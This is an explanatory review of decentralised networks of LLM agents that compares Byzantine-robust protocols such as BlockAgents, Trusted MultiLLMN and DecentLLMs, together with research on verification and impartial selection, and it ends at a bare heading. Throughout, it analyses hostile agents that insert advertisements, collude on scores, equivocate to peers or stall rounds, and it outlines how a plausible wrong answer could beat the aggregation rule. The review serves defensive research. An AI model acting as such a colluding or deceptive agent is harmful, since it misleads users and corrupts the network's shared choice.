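# Separate generators and evaluators with robust vote aggregation in decentralised LLM networks

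## Choosing one answer when no participant can be trusted

An open network of language-model agents is a set of programs that jointly answer users' requests. Each program is built on a large language model (LLM), and different people and companies run the programs on their own machines. The network must choose one answer to each user's prompt, even though no central party vouches for that answer and any agent may run a weak model, a broken one, or one whose owner wants to show the user an advertisement.

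In one family of designs, generators write candidate answers to the prompt, and a separate group of agents, the evaluators, scores or ranks them. An aggregation rule then combines the evaluators' scores for each answer into a single result, which decides which candidate the user gets. An ordinary average works poorly here because a single evaluator can drag down a good answer by giving it a zero, so these designs use rules that resist extreme scores.

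How much protection that gives depends on who is in the network. *A Trustworthy Multi-LLM Network* (2025) says an agent can be hostile because its device carries a Trojan or a virus, its operator is malicious, or its model was built to deceive, as with WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals. Researchers in distributed computing call any such participant Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily. It can lie, stay silent, send different messages to different peers, or collude with other Byzantine agents.

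Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, give examples of dishonest LLM agents: a generator that inserts advertisements into its answer, and a colluding evaluator that gives that answer full marks and all others zero. They call an agent honest if it follows the protocol, though an honest agent can still be wrong because LLMs hallucinate. They assume an honest majority among the generators and, separately, among the evaluators. Because this assumption counts agents, it offers little protection if one party can register as many as it likes (a Sybil attack).

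### Which model ran, and whether the answer is good

A user of such a network worries that a machine ran something cheaper than the model its owner advertises and, separately, that the answer is bad.

Checks on the computation can detect a substituted model. In *HadAgent* (2026), a proposal for serving LLMs over a blockchain, a coordinating node gives a task to other nodes, which run it with fixed model weights, input and decoding settings so that the output is the same every time. The coordinating node repeats the computation and signs a record that includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model. All the coordinating nodes periodically re-check a random sample of recent tasks, so no node can predict which of its tasks will be audited. Other designs avoid repeating the computation by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm a statement about a computation without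 seeing the private data behind it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, describes DAO-Agent, a system that uses these proofs to check, in constant time, the work its agents do off the blockchain.

Proof that a node ran the advertised model doesn't show that its answer is good, because the advertised model can hallucinate and a substituted one may answer well. Someone still has to judge the answer itself, and in an open network the evaluators are no more trustworthy than the generators.

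### Three ways to settle on one answer

The simplest procedure is a majority vote over the final answers, which works when answers come from a short list. If four of seven agents answer C to a multiple-choice question, the network returns C. A hostile minority cannot change that result if the honest agents are a majority and all know the subject.

The procedure fails on free text because counting votes requires matching answers. Suppose five honest agents correctly explain, each in its own words, why a bridge failed, and two hostile agents submit identical false explanations. The false explanation wins with two votes, because each correct one has only one. Requiring more than half of the votes would block the false explanation, but it would also block the correct ones and leave the user without an answer. The network could group texts by meaning, but then it would need an evaluator it can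 trust to decide which texts mean the same thing. Even when answers do match, voting selects the most common one, so a lone agent that gets a hard problem right loses to several that make the same mistake.

A leader-based protocol avoids the matching problem. One agent proposes an answer and the others vote to accept or reject it, so each vote is a yes or no however long the text is. Replicated databases and blockchains have worked this way for decades, but in those systems a proposal is either valid or invalid and any valid one will do, whereas answers to a prompt vary in quality.

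In the remaining procedure, evaluators score every candidate and an aggregation rule picks the winner. The candidates don't need to match each other, and none gets special standing because of who wrote it. The procedure requires a lot of reading, since seven generators and seven evaluators make 49 assessments for one prompt. The result is also limited by how well the evaluators can tell good answers from bad.

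### Two leader-based systems: BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN

BlockAgents, which Bei Chen and colleagues presented at a conference in Changsha in July 2024, already had separate generators and evaluators. In Jo and Park's account, each agent starts out in one of these roles. The generators submit answers, and each evaluator then tries to build a block, a blockchain record of its assessments of the answers and the resulting rewards. The first evaluator to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the block over several rounds and vote on it. The block goes on the chain if a majority approves it. If the leader does not win a majority within a preset number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader.

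The reported figures on BlockAgents' resistance to attack are hard to interpret. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that BlockAgents kept the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy under 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks under 5%. But it describes BlockAgents as a defence for model training, whereas the BlockAgents paper's title refers to "multi-agent coordination" and Jo and Park describe agents answering a task.

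In Trusted MultiLLMN, Luo and colleagues' system, every node can both write and judge answers, so there are no separate evaluators. The node that receives the user's request becomes the leader. It writes an answer and sends it, with the prompt, to the other voting nodes. Each writes its own answer and compares the two, voting no if it judges its own answer better and yes otherwise. The leader then adds up the weight of the yes votes, including its own. If they hold more than two-thirds of the voting weight, the leader sends the other nodes a cryptographic proof of the vote and starts a confirmation round, which again needs two-thirds. If that passes, the answer goes on the blockchain and to the user.

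The two-thirds threshold comes from older consensus protocols. Any two groups that each hold more than two-thirds of the votes must share more than one-third of them. If Byzantine nodes hold less than one-third, at least one honest node belongs to both groups, and an honest node does not confirm two conflicting records. The threshold therefore prevents the network from accepting two different results, but it does not ensure that the chosen answer is good.

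The novelty lies in the weights. The weight that leader *i* gives to node *j* is

W(i,j) = α·A(i,j) + β·B(i,j), with α + β = 1,

where A is node *j*'s share of all the answer-quality scores and B its share of all the trust scores, both as the leader sees them after the previous round. A node with a poor record keeps its vote, but the vote counts for less. There is an awkward point here that the protocol leaves open: the leader, whose own answer is up for approval, also sets the weight of everyone who votes on it.

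To find starting values for A, Luo and colleagues had 15 volunteers rate ten models out of 100. Qwen 2.5 averaged 88.7 and received a quality weight of 0.206, while SparkDesk averaged 77.6 and received 0.027. An 11-point gap in ratings thus gave Qwen 2.5 more than seven times SparkDesk's voting power. The two top-rated models, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, together held 0.381 of the quality weight. If quality alone set the weights, an attacker who took over those two nodes could block every proposal. Weighting by reputation helps against bad nodes with bad records, but it increases the harm that a compromised, well-regarded node can do.

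The trust scores have no measurement behind them at all. Luo and colleagues drew them from an assumed normal distribution and then simulated the voting, and on their measure of "consensus security" the weighted vote beat three older protocols. That measure is the probability that a vote passes. With *n* voters, a probability *p* that any one of them votes yes, and a variance σ² in the weights, they approximate it as

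P(pass) = 1 − Φ( (2/3 − p) / √(n·p·σ² + p(1 − p)/n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ten voters of equal weight, *p* = 0.8 gives about 85% and *p* = 0.6 about 33%. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the proposal deserved to pass. A bad answer that sails through counts towards security exactly as a good one does.

The evidence for answer quality is a satisfaction survey. The volunteers rated Trusted MultiLLMN's answers above those of a single randomly chosen model and those of a network without the consensus step. But the quality weights came from the same 15 people's ratings on the same set of questions, so the result may show little more than that the system was fitted to their preferences.

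### How the fourth-best answer wins

A deeper problem with voting on one proposal is that a mediocre answer can pass even when every agent is honest. Jo and Park illustrate this with seven agents whose answers differ in quality. Agents 1 to 7 are in order from best answer to worst, and Agent 4 is the leader. Agents 1, 2 and 3 vote no because their own answers are better. Agents 5, 6 and 7 vote yes because theirs are worse, and Agent 4 votes for itself. Agent 4's answer passes with four votes out of seven, and the three better answers that already exist go unused.

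In general a leader whose answer ranks *r*-th among *n* collects *n* − *r* + 1 votes under this rule, its own included. For seven agents:

| Rank of the leader's answer | Yes votes | Passes with a majority (4 votes) | Passes with more than two-thirds (5 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 4 | yes | no |
| 5 | 3 | no | no |
| 6 | 2 | no | no |
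| 7 | 1 | no | no |

A stricter threshold returns the best answer a little more often but takes more rounds. If the network draws a leader at random and redraws after every failure, the majority rule returns the best answer one time in four and needs 1.75 rounds on average. The two-thirds rule returns it one time in three and needs 2.33 rounds. A unanimity rule would accept only the best answer, but one silent agent could then prevent the network from accepting any answer.

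Hostile voters allow even worse answers to pass. If two of the seven agents are replaced with ones that always vote yes, the fourth-best of the five honest answers wins a majority with two honest votes and two hostile ones. The hostile pair still cannot get a worthless answer of its own accepted, because all five honest agents would vote against it.

The example combines features of two systems. Its voters compare the proposal with their own answers, as in Trusted MultiLLMN, but decide by simple majority, as in BlockAgents. Jo and Park describe the voters in BlockAgents as evaluators, who may not have written an answer themselves. Evaluators who had read every candidate could in principle reject a mediocre choice. In both systems, however, voters accept or reject a single proposal rather than choose the best of the available answers. The table also assumes that agents rank their own work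 correctly. An overconfident agent with a poor answer would vote against good proposals too.

### Delay from hostile leaders

A leader that fails to win its vote uses up a round, and rounds are slow here because the other agents have to call an LLM before they can vote. A hostile leader can therefore delay the network without getting anything accepted, by proposing nonsense or nothing at all. Three hostile leaders in a row waste three rounds if the leader changes every round, or nine if each leader may try up to three times, as in Jo and Park's model of a BlockAgents-style protocol. In their simulation, the delay grew almost linearly with the number of Byzantine agents for both kinds of protocol.

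That simulation assumes the worst case, in which all the hostile leaders come first. If leaders are instead drawn at random and two agents in seven are hostile, the chance that three successive draws all pick a hostile agent is (2/7)³, or about 2%. But when the next leader is known in advance, an attacker can disrupt the process by knocking out that one machine, and then the next.

In the published description of Trusted MultiLLMN, the leader is whichever node the user contacts, though Jo and Park describe the leader role as rotating. If the other nodes catch the leader misbehaving, Luo and colleagues' system advises the user to ask models on different devices, so the user has to retry the query.

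### What later designs changed

BlockAgents already separated generators from evaluators, but only one evaluator's assessments went into the block, and the others could only accept or refuse them. DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park proposed as a replacement, keeps this separation but removes the leader. All evaluators score all candidates in the same round, and each applies the same aggregation rule to the same set of scores. A hostile generator can then spoil only one candidate and cannot delay anyone beyond a fixed time limit, and without a leader, an attacker has to target the scores instead. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues, also treats leader-based coordination as open to manipulation, and makes the same criticism of schemes that rely on agents' own reports of their confidence.

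## A protocol with separate generators and evaluators, step by step

In DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park published in July 2025, all the generators receive each user prompt and write their answers at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each generator then sends its answer to all the evaluators by reliable broadcast, a procedure that gives every honest recipient the same text. If a generator has sent nothing by the deadline, the evaluators go on without it.

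Every evaluator reads every answer and marks it on five criteria, each from 0 to 20, so a perfect answer gets 100. The five marks for one answer form a score vector. In the example that Jo and Park publish in full, nine evaluators judge ten answers, so each evaluator produces ten vectors, or 50 numbers.

The evaluators then broadcast their vectors to one another. Every honest evaluator now holds the same 90 vectors and can do the rest alone. For each answer, it computes the geometric median of the nine vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme vectors cannot move this point very far. From each median it derives a single number that Jo and Park call the robust score. The answer with the highest robust score wins, and a fixed tie-break rule decides between equal scores. Because all honest evaluators run the same calculation on the same data,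 they pick the same winner without voting on it. The network records the result on a shared ledger.

The geometric median has no general formula, so software approximates it in repeated steps. Two honest evaluators that stop at different points could therefore disagree about the winner in a near-tie.

In Trusted MultiLLMN, the leader-based system from the previous section, the voting nodes also write answers and send them to the leader with their votes. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the leader uses those answers only to adjust the voting weights for the next round, so the user never sees them, however good they are. DecentLLMs therefore does little extra work to write answers, but it does more to evaluate them, because every evaluator has to judge every candidate.

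### Why every evaluator must receive the same message

The protocol would fail if a hostile evaluator could report different scores to different peers. Suppose there are three evaluators, one of them hostile, and two answers, A and B. The first honest evaluator gives A 80 and B 70, and the second gives A 70 and B 80. The hostile one tells the first that it gave A 90 and B 60, and tells the second the opposite. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each honest evaluator take the middle of the three totals:

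| | Totals for A | Middle | Totals for B | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First honest evaluator | 70, 80, 90 | 80 | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | A |
| Second honest evaluator | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 70, 80, 90 | 80 | B |

Both have correctly applied a rule that resists extreme scores, but the network still has two winners. A hostile generator can cause a similar problem by sending a clean answer to some evaluators and a version with an advertisement to the others. The median would then combine scores for two different texts.

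Reliable broadcast rules this out. *Flavours of Broadcast* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, gives the standard definition, which has two conditions. Agreement means that if one honest party outputs a value, all honest parties output that value. Validity means that if the sender is honest, the value they output is the one it sent. Neither condition prevents a hostile agent from telling everyone the same lie, so the aggregation rule has to deal with that.

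Recipients commonly reach agreement by checking with each other. The sender signs its message, and the recipients pass on what they received. If two different texts carry the sender's signature, the honest agents have proof that the sender cheated, and they ignore the sender. This takes several rounds of messages, so the agents need to know how long to wait before they can be sure no more are coming.

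DecentLLMs assumes a synchronous network, meaning one with a known upper limit on message delays. *Randomized vs. Deterministic?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Jo and Park cite for their broadcast step, compares how many faulty agents different networks can tolerate. With a known limit, agreement is possible as long as fewer than half of the agents are faulty, but the threshold drops to a third when there is no known limit. A group of 15 evaluators could therefore tolerate seven faulty ones in the first case and four in the second.

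The lower figure applies because, without a deadline, an agent cannot tell a slow peer from a silent one. If *f* of the *n* agents may be silent, it has to proceed once it has *n* − *f* messages. But the *f* missing agents may be honest and just slow, in which case *f* of the messages it has could come from hostile agents. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest messages, which outnumber the hostile ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

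Trusted MultiLLMN takes its one-third limit from protocols built for networks with no known bound on delay. DecentLLMs' higher tolerance therefore comes partly from assuming that such a bound exists, and partly from the way it scores answers.

That assumption is demanding for language models. In the classification that Zhang and colleagues use, the limit has to cover processing as well as transmission. Processing here includes the time an LLM takes to write or judge an answer, which depends on the length of the text and how busy the machine is. If the deadline is tight, slow but honest evaluators miss it and count as faulty, which reduces the honest majority. A longer deadline delays every request that involves a silent agent.

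### What each honest majority is for

Jo and Park assume an honest majority among both the generators and the evaluators, but the one among the evaluators matters more. Majority voting would need most generators to be right as well as honest. DecentLLMs can return a good answer if a single generator writes one and the evaluators recognise it. In the published example, nine of the ten generators followed the protocol, but only five of those nine answered correctly.

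The evaluators' majority matters far more than the generators'. A hostile majority of evaluators could agree on scores and choose the winner, however many good answers the generators had written. Jo and Park's resilience test shows that even an honest majority does not guarantee the right result.

### The accuracy test

Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs on 100 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It answered 71 correctly. They report 64 correct answers for a leader-based protocol with a two-thirds threshold and 50 for one that needs only a majority.

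Instead of running the two leader-based protocols, they ranked the generators' answers by score and assumed that the leader's answer always held a fixed place. For *N* generators, this place was (*N* + 1)/3 under the two-thirds rule and (*N* + 1)/2 under the majority rule, both rounded up. With seven generators, these are third and fourth place, the lowest ranks at which a leader can still win the vote.

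The three results describe three places on the same ranked list. The top answer was right 71 times, and answers further down were right 64 and 50 times. This is decent evidence that the evaluators' ranking tracks correctness, but much weaker evidence about leader-based protocols, because the assumption gives them the lowest-ranked answer that can pass on every question. If the network draws leaders at random, a leader that wins a majority among seven agents is equally likely to hold any of the first four places, so its average rank is 2.5 rather than the assumed 4. Under the two-thirds rule, the average is 2 rather than 3.

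The assumption can be even harsher. With ten generators, the formula for the majority rule gives sixth place, where a leader would get five of the ten votes, including its own, and would lose.

The two-thirds baseline also leaves out the voting weights, which are the main idea of Trusted MultiLLMN. With Luo and colleagues' starting weights, the two best-rated models together have enough quality weight to block a proposal. If quality alone set the votes and those two models had written the two best answers, no answer ranked third or lower could pass.

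The sample of a hundred questions is also small. If the results came from independent samples, the 7-point lead over the two-thirds figure would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce, and the 21-point lead would be about three. Since all the figures come from the same questions, comparing the results question by question would be a more precise test.

The bigger gap is that Jo and Park left out two comparisons. They did not test a plain majority vote over the generators' final answers, which would have been easy because MMLU-Pro questions have a short list of options, and would have needed no evaluators. They also did not have an evaluator answer the questions alone. The evaluators were much stronger models than the generators and included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, so one of them might well have got more than 71 questions right by itself. If so,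 using that model to answer the questions would have worked better than using it to judge weaker models' answers. Without this comparison, the test can't show whether the protocol improved on its best single model.

### The latency test

DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach an answer, regardless of the number of Byzantine agents. Jo and Park compare this with the worst-case simulation from the previous section, in which each hostile leader slows down the leader-based protocols.

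The flat line is believable because the evaluators exchange their scores only once, and a hostile evaluator can at most stay silent until the deadline.

How much this helps in practice depends on how often leaders fail. If two agents in seven are hostile and the network draws each leader at random, there are on average only 0.4 hostile leaders before the first honest one. In DecentLLMs, every evaluator reads every answer for every request, even when nobody is attacking. The score vectors are tiny, so sending them can account for very little of the 221 seconds. Most of that time presumably goes to LLM calls and waiting for deadlines, which better networking would not shorten.

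### One question in full

Jo and Park publish all the scores for one question. In the table below, G0 to G9 are the ten generators' answers. A hostile generator wrote G9, and the hostile evaluator colludes with that generator.

| Evaluator | G0 | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 | G6 | G7 | G8 | G9 (hostile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 63 | 95 | 92 | 75 | 46 | 50 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 6 |
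| Sonnet 3.7 | 21 | 98 | 99 | 55 | 45 | 41 | 89 | 99 | 100 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 100 | 75 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 99 | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 94 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 38 |
| o3 | 52 | 83 | 66 | 57 | 44 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 66 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 49 | 53 | 60 | 19 | 42 | 27 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31 | 52 | 79 | 49 | 27 | 17 | 79 | 84 | 49 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
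| Hostile evaluator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Robust score, rounded** | 45 | 84 | 80 | 56 | 44 | 42 | 85 | 88 | 83 | 29 |
| **Correct?** | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The network returns G7, which is correct. The hostile evaluator gives G9 full marks and everything else zero, and G9 still comes last. The protocol is supposed to produce this result, but an ordinary average of the nine totals would also have put G7 first, so the example does not show that the geometric median was needed.

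The honest evaluators differ a great deal in their scoring. The highest score o4-mini gave was 66, while Qwen3-32B gave five answers 100. G5, which is wrong, got 17 from one honest evaluator and 94 from another. Sonnet 3.7 gave its highest score to G8, which is also wrong and finished fourth, ahead of two correct answers. Jo and Park acknowledge the problem and leave better scoring to future work.

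The paper does not explain how it turns a median with five entries into a single robust score. The natural guess is that it adds up the five entries. The score cannot be the median of the nine totals, because for G7 that would be 84, not 88.2. Anyone who rebuilds the protocol has to choose a method, and the choice could change the outcome, because the five best answers are within eight points of each other and one of them is wrong.

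### Adding hostile evaluators

For the resilience test, Jo and Park kept the eight honest evaluators and the same question, and added hostile evaluators one at a time. The network still returned a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but returned the hostile generator's answer with seven. An ordinary average would have returned a correct answer with up to five, if every added evaluator scored as the first one did.

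The protocol fails with eight honest evaluators and seven hostile ones, even though this satisfies its main assumption of an honest majority. Jo and Park treat this failure as expected because, in describing the test, they require the number of hostile evaluators to be less than half the total *rounded down*, which is seven for 15 evaluators. This allows at most six hostile evaluators, while the honest majority they assume elsewhere allows seven.

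The two limits are the same for an even number of evaluators and differ by one for an odd number, which matters in a small group. With five evaluators, an honest majority allows two hostile ones and the stricter limit allows one. With three, an honest majority allows one and the stricter limit allows none.

Even the stricter limit does not guarantee that a good answer wins. It concerns how far hostile evaluators can move a median, and even a moderate shift can change which answer comes first. In the test, the hostile answer began to overtake some honest ones once there were three hostile evaluators. Jo and Park conclude that the network reaches its full tolerance only if the good answers score high enough to begin with.

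In this example, the honest evaluators gave G7 an average of about 89 and G9 an average of about 23. The hostile answers in Jo and Park's tests contained advertisements and altered numbers, which a strong model notices easily, so the attackers had to make up a gap of 66 points. A competent attacker would submit something plausible, such as G8 in the table. If the one hostile evaluator had given its 100 to G8 instead of G9, both an ordinary average and the plain median of the totals would have returned G8. The published totals are not enough to work out which answer the geometric median of the full vectors would have returned.

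Jo and Park acknowledge that widely differing scores, even from honest evaluators, can leave the geometric median vulnerable. They write that their test did not show this because the hostile answers were so obviously bad. They suggest adding several rounds of debate before the final scores, in which the generators improve their answers or the evaluators narrow their differences. Each round would require more LLM calls, adding to the 221 seconds. It would also let hostile evaluators argue with the honest ones, which they cannot do now.

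Lee and colleagues, who did not develop the protocol, make the same criticism, calling it "brittle under high-variance scoring". They also point out that every generator must connect to every evaluator. Ten generators and nine evaluators need 90 connections, and doubling both groups would quadruple that number. However, they argue these points without testing DecentLLMs. The only rival in their experiments was CP-WBFT, which relies on agents' own reports of their confidence. They also describe the aggregation rule as a geometric mean, which is a different calculation from the one the protocol uses. No one appears to have published an independent replication of Jo and Park's results, or a test of the protocol against hostile answers that are hard to recognise.

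## Why separate the agents that answer from those that judge

Having every evaluator read every answer takes extra work, but there are two arguments for it. Choosing among several answers can give a better result than trusting one generator, and evaluators with no competing answer of their own have less to gain by lying. Even if both arguments are right, agents in different roles may not be independent of each other.

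### How much several attempts can add

Suppose each of *N* generators answers correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If nine generators are each right 40% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁹, or about 0.99. But a network that returned one of the nine answers at random would be right only 40% of the time. If it returned an answer only when at least five of the nine generators agreed on it, it would return the right one about 27% of the time. The network therefore needs a way to identify the correct answer among the nine.

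The 0.99 also assumes that every question is equally hard. If the generators are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half, their average is still 40%, but nine of them together produce a correct answer only half the time. (A later section deals with errors that agents share.)

Evaluators make mistakes too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models an evaluator that accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*. If the network returns one of the accepted answers at random, it is right with probability

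τ*p* / (τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)) × [1 − (1 − τ*p* − *f*(1 − *p*))^*N*].

The square bracket is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one answer, and the fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct. With more generators the bracket approaches 1, which leaves the fraction as a ceiling. For *p* = 0.4 and τ = 0.9:

| Wrong answers that the evaluator accepts | Accuracy with 9 generators | Accuracy with unlimited generators |
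|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 5% | 91% | 92% |
| 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% |

An evaluator that accepts one in five wrong answers captures about 60% of the possible gain, and adding generators will not capture the remainder. An evaluator that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing.

DecentLLMs returns the highest-scoring answer, so it returns a wrong answer only if that answer outscores every correct one. The evaluators' occasional leniency therefore does less harm here than in the table. But each extra generator adds another chance that a plausible wrong answer will score highest.

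A good selector can choose wrong answers far less often than a majority vote. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a model answered each question 32 times, and the test kept only questions that received both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, while a separate selector model did so 3.1% of the time. Countdown suits selection unusually well because checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic.

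*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for video questions. It compares a pipeline in which an evaluator chooses among candidate answers with the same evaluator answering alone. With one evaluator on the TempCompass benchmark, the pipeline was about one point less accurate. Where a majority vote was already close to the best result observed, no evaluator in the study improved on it. Jo and Park's test includes neither baseline, although once the candidate answers exist, the vote needs no further model calls and the evaluator's own answer needs only one.

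### When judging is easier than answering

The quality argument depends on evaluators being able to recognise a good answer more reliably than generators can write one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Factoring a large number is a standard example, because finding the factors is hard but anyone can multiply them to check.

Judging an answer can also be harder than producing one, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. If a question has exactly one correct answer, a model that can produce it can also judge other answers by comparing them with its own. But if a question has many correct answers, a generator needs to find only one, while an evaluator has to tell whether any given answer is correct. The paper compares the set of correct answers to a dartboard, which gets easier to hit as it grows, while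 its edge may stay hard to trace. Some questions with many correct answers are still easy to judge because a simple rule settles them, such as a request for an odd number. Most of the explanations and advice that users ask a chatbot for have no such rule.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit of checking across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Their measure is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy, which is the ceiling in the formula above minus *p*. Mathematical and logical tasks gained the most. Models that checked their own answers gained little on any task, and the benefit was usually greatest when the evaluator came from a different model family. (A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3.)

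Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent models gain little from rechecking their own answers because they already check them while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The generators' strength also matters. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks and found that strong generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In the example above, with *p* = 0.4 and τ = 0.9, a 68% rejection rate would allow an accuracy of up to 65%, while a 17% rate would allow at most 42%, barely better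 than picking at random.

The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which could explain some of that drop, but the trend held for nearly all the evaluators. Zhou and colleagues think the trend arises because weak models contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument.

Hard questions cause a different problem. The evaluators tended to solve the problem themselves and compare solutions, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections they examined on hard problems. Judging then amounts to answering again, and the gap between the two disappears. On hard maths problems, the accuracy of stronger evaluators soon levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

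Selection works best when a strong model judges weaker ones. On a set of 181 fairly easy maths problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Jo and Park's test of DecentLLMs had this advantage, since their largest generator had only 27 billion parameters. A network whose generators are as capable as its evaluators would probably gain less.

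The evidence on factual questions is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test that found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of questions from search engine users, but argues that the gap does exist for facts and closes for the ones models know best. The gap can also reverse. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses a study in which LLMs were better at writing test oracles, which define what a program should output, than at telling which ones were correct.

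None of this requires separate roles. The benefit Lu and colleagues found comes from using different *models*. A network where every agent both answers and judges could get the same benefit, as long as agents didn't judge their own answers and their models were varied enough. The case for separate roles therefore depends more on incentives.

### When candidates vote on each other

An agent competing to have its own answer chosen has an incentive to mark down its rivals, even if it would otherwise judge them fairly. Economists and computer scientists study this problem as impartial selection, in which a group chooses one of its own members by vote. A voting rule is impartial if no member can change its own chance of winning by changing its votes.

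Giving the prize to whoever has the most votes is not impartial. If two agents are tied for first and one has voted for the other, the voter can win by withdrawing that vote.

Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) proved in *Sum of Us* that no rule without randomness solves the problem. Suppose two agents, A and B, vote for each other, and the rule must pick one of them, say A. If B then withdraws its vote, an impartial rule must still pick A, because B's own vote cannot affect whether B wins. The rule has then chosen an agent with no votes over an agent with one. Alon and colleagues showed that the same failure is unavoidable in groups of any size, even if the rule may choose everyone except one member.

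Requiring every agent to vote does not help much. Holzman and Moulin independently studied the case where each agent nominates exactly one other. Fischer and Klimm (2013) summarise the limits that the two groups found in *Optimal Impartial Selection*. In the worst case, an impartial rule without randomness picks an agent with one vote over an agent that everybody else voted for.

### Splitting the group at random

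Alon and colleagues solve this by tossing a coin for each agent to make it either a voter or a candidate. Only voters' votes for candidates count, and the candidate with the most of these votes wins. Agents gain nothing by lying, because voters cannot win and candidates' own votes don't count.

The price is a weaker guarantee about the winner. Suppose the most popular agent would get *D* votes if everyone voted:

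1. It lands among the candidates with probability 1/2.
2. Each of its *D* supporters lands among the voters with probability 1/2, so on average *D*/2 of its votes count.
3. If it is a candidate, the winner must have at least as many counted votes as it does, or *D*/2 on average.

The winner's expected number of votes is therefore at least 1/2 × *D*/2, or *D*/4. The rule does no better when a large group casts only one vote, because it counts that vote only if the voter and its favourite land on the right sides. Fischer and Klimm showed that the guarantee improves with more votes. It rises to 3/8 of *D* when the most popular agent has two votes and about 0.43 of *D* when it has eight, but it never exceeds half of *D*.

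The main drawback is that half of the time the best candidate is among the voters and cannot win. Fischer and Klimm reduce this loss by dividing the agents into more than two groups. As their rule proceeds, it counts votes from more groups for fewer remaining candidates. With *k* groups the guarantee is (*k* − 1)/(2*k*), which is 1/4 for two groups and 0.45 for ten. In the limit, the rule takes the agents one at a time in random order and guarantees one half.

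No impartial rule can guarantee more than 1/2 if agents may abstain. When A and B vote for each other, at least one of them, say A, wins with probability at most 1/2. If A withdraws its vote, its chance of winning stays the same, but it is now the only agent that has received a vote. If every agent has to vote, Fischer and Klimm's rule guarantees at least 7/12, and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4.

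DecentLLMs avoids the coin toss by using the same two groups for every request. This also removes the motive to lie, but it loses the guarantee, since the best potential generator may be an evaluator every time. Roughly this happened in Jo and Park's test, where the strongest models never got to submit an answer. Redrawing the roles for each request would let every agent compete some of the time, but someone would have to run the draw, and a later section considers who.

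The guarantees also concern votes, and votes are useful only if they reflect quality. The theory assumes that agents judge others honestly when their own chances are not at stake. Alon and colleagues distinguish this assumption from work on malicious agents, which aim to disrupt the choice.

Collusion is a more serious problem because agents can collude purely out of self-interest. Alon and colleagues studied rules under which no group of agents can all improve their chances by lying together. They found that such a rule can do almost no better than choosing a winner at random. With ten agents, it can guarantee at most a ninth of the top candidate's votes, while a random draw guarantees a tenth. The bound holds even if the rule only has to resist collusion between pairs of agents.

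The proof for ten agents starts with the case where nobody votes. At least two agents must then each have a chance of 1/9 or less, because otherwise the chances would add up to more than 1. If those two vote for each other and the rule resists pairs, at least one of them gains nothing, so its chance is still at most 1/9. If that agent then withdraws its own vote, its chance cannot change, so the only agent to receive a vote has a chance of at most 1/9.

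A network with fixed roles still has this problem. An evaluator has no answer of its own to promote, but its owner may also run a generator, or another owner may pay for a high score. In DecentLLMs, only the honest majority and the aggregation rule protect against such collusion.

### The same model in both roles

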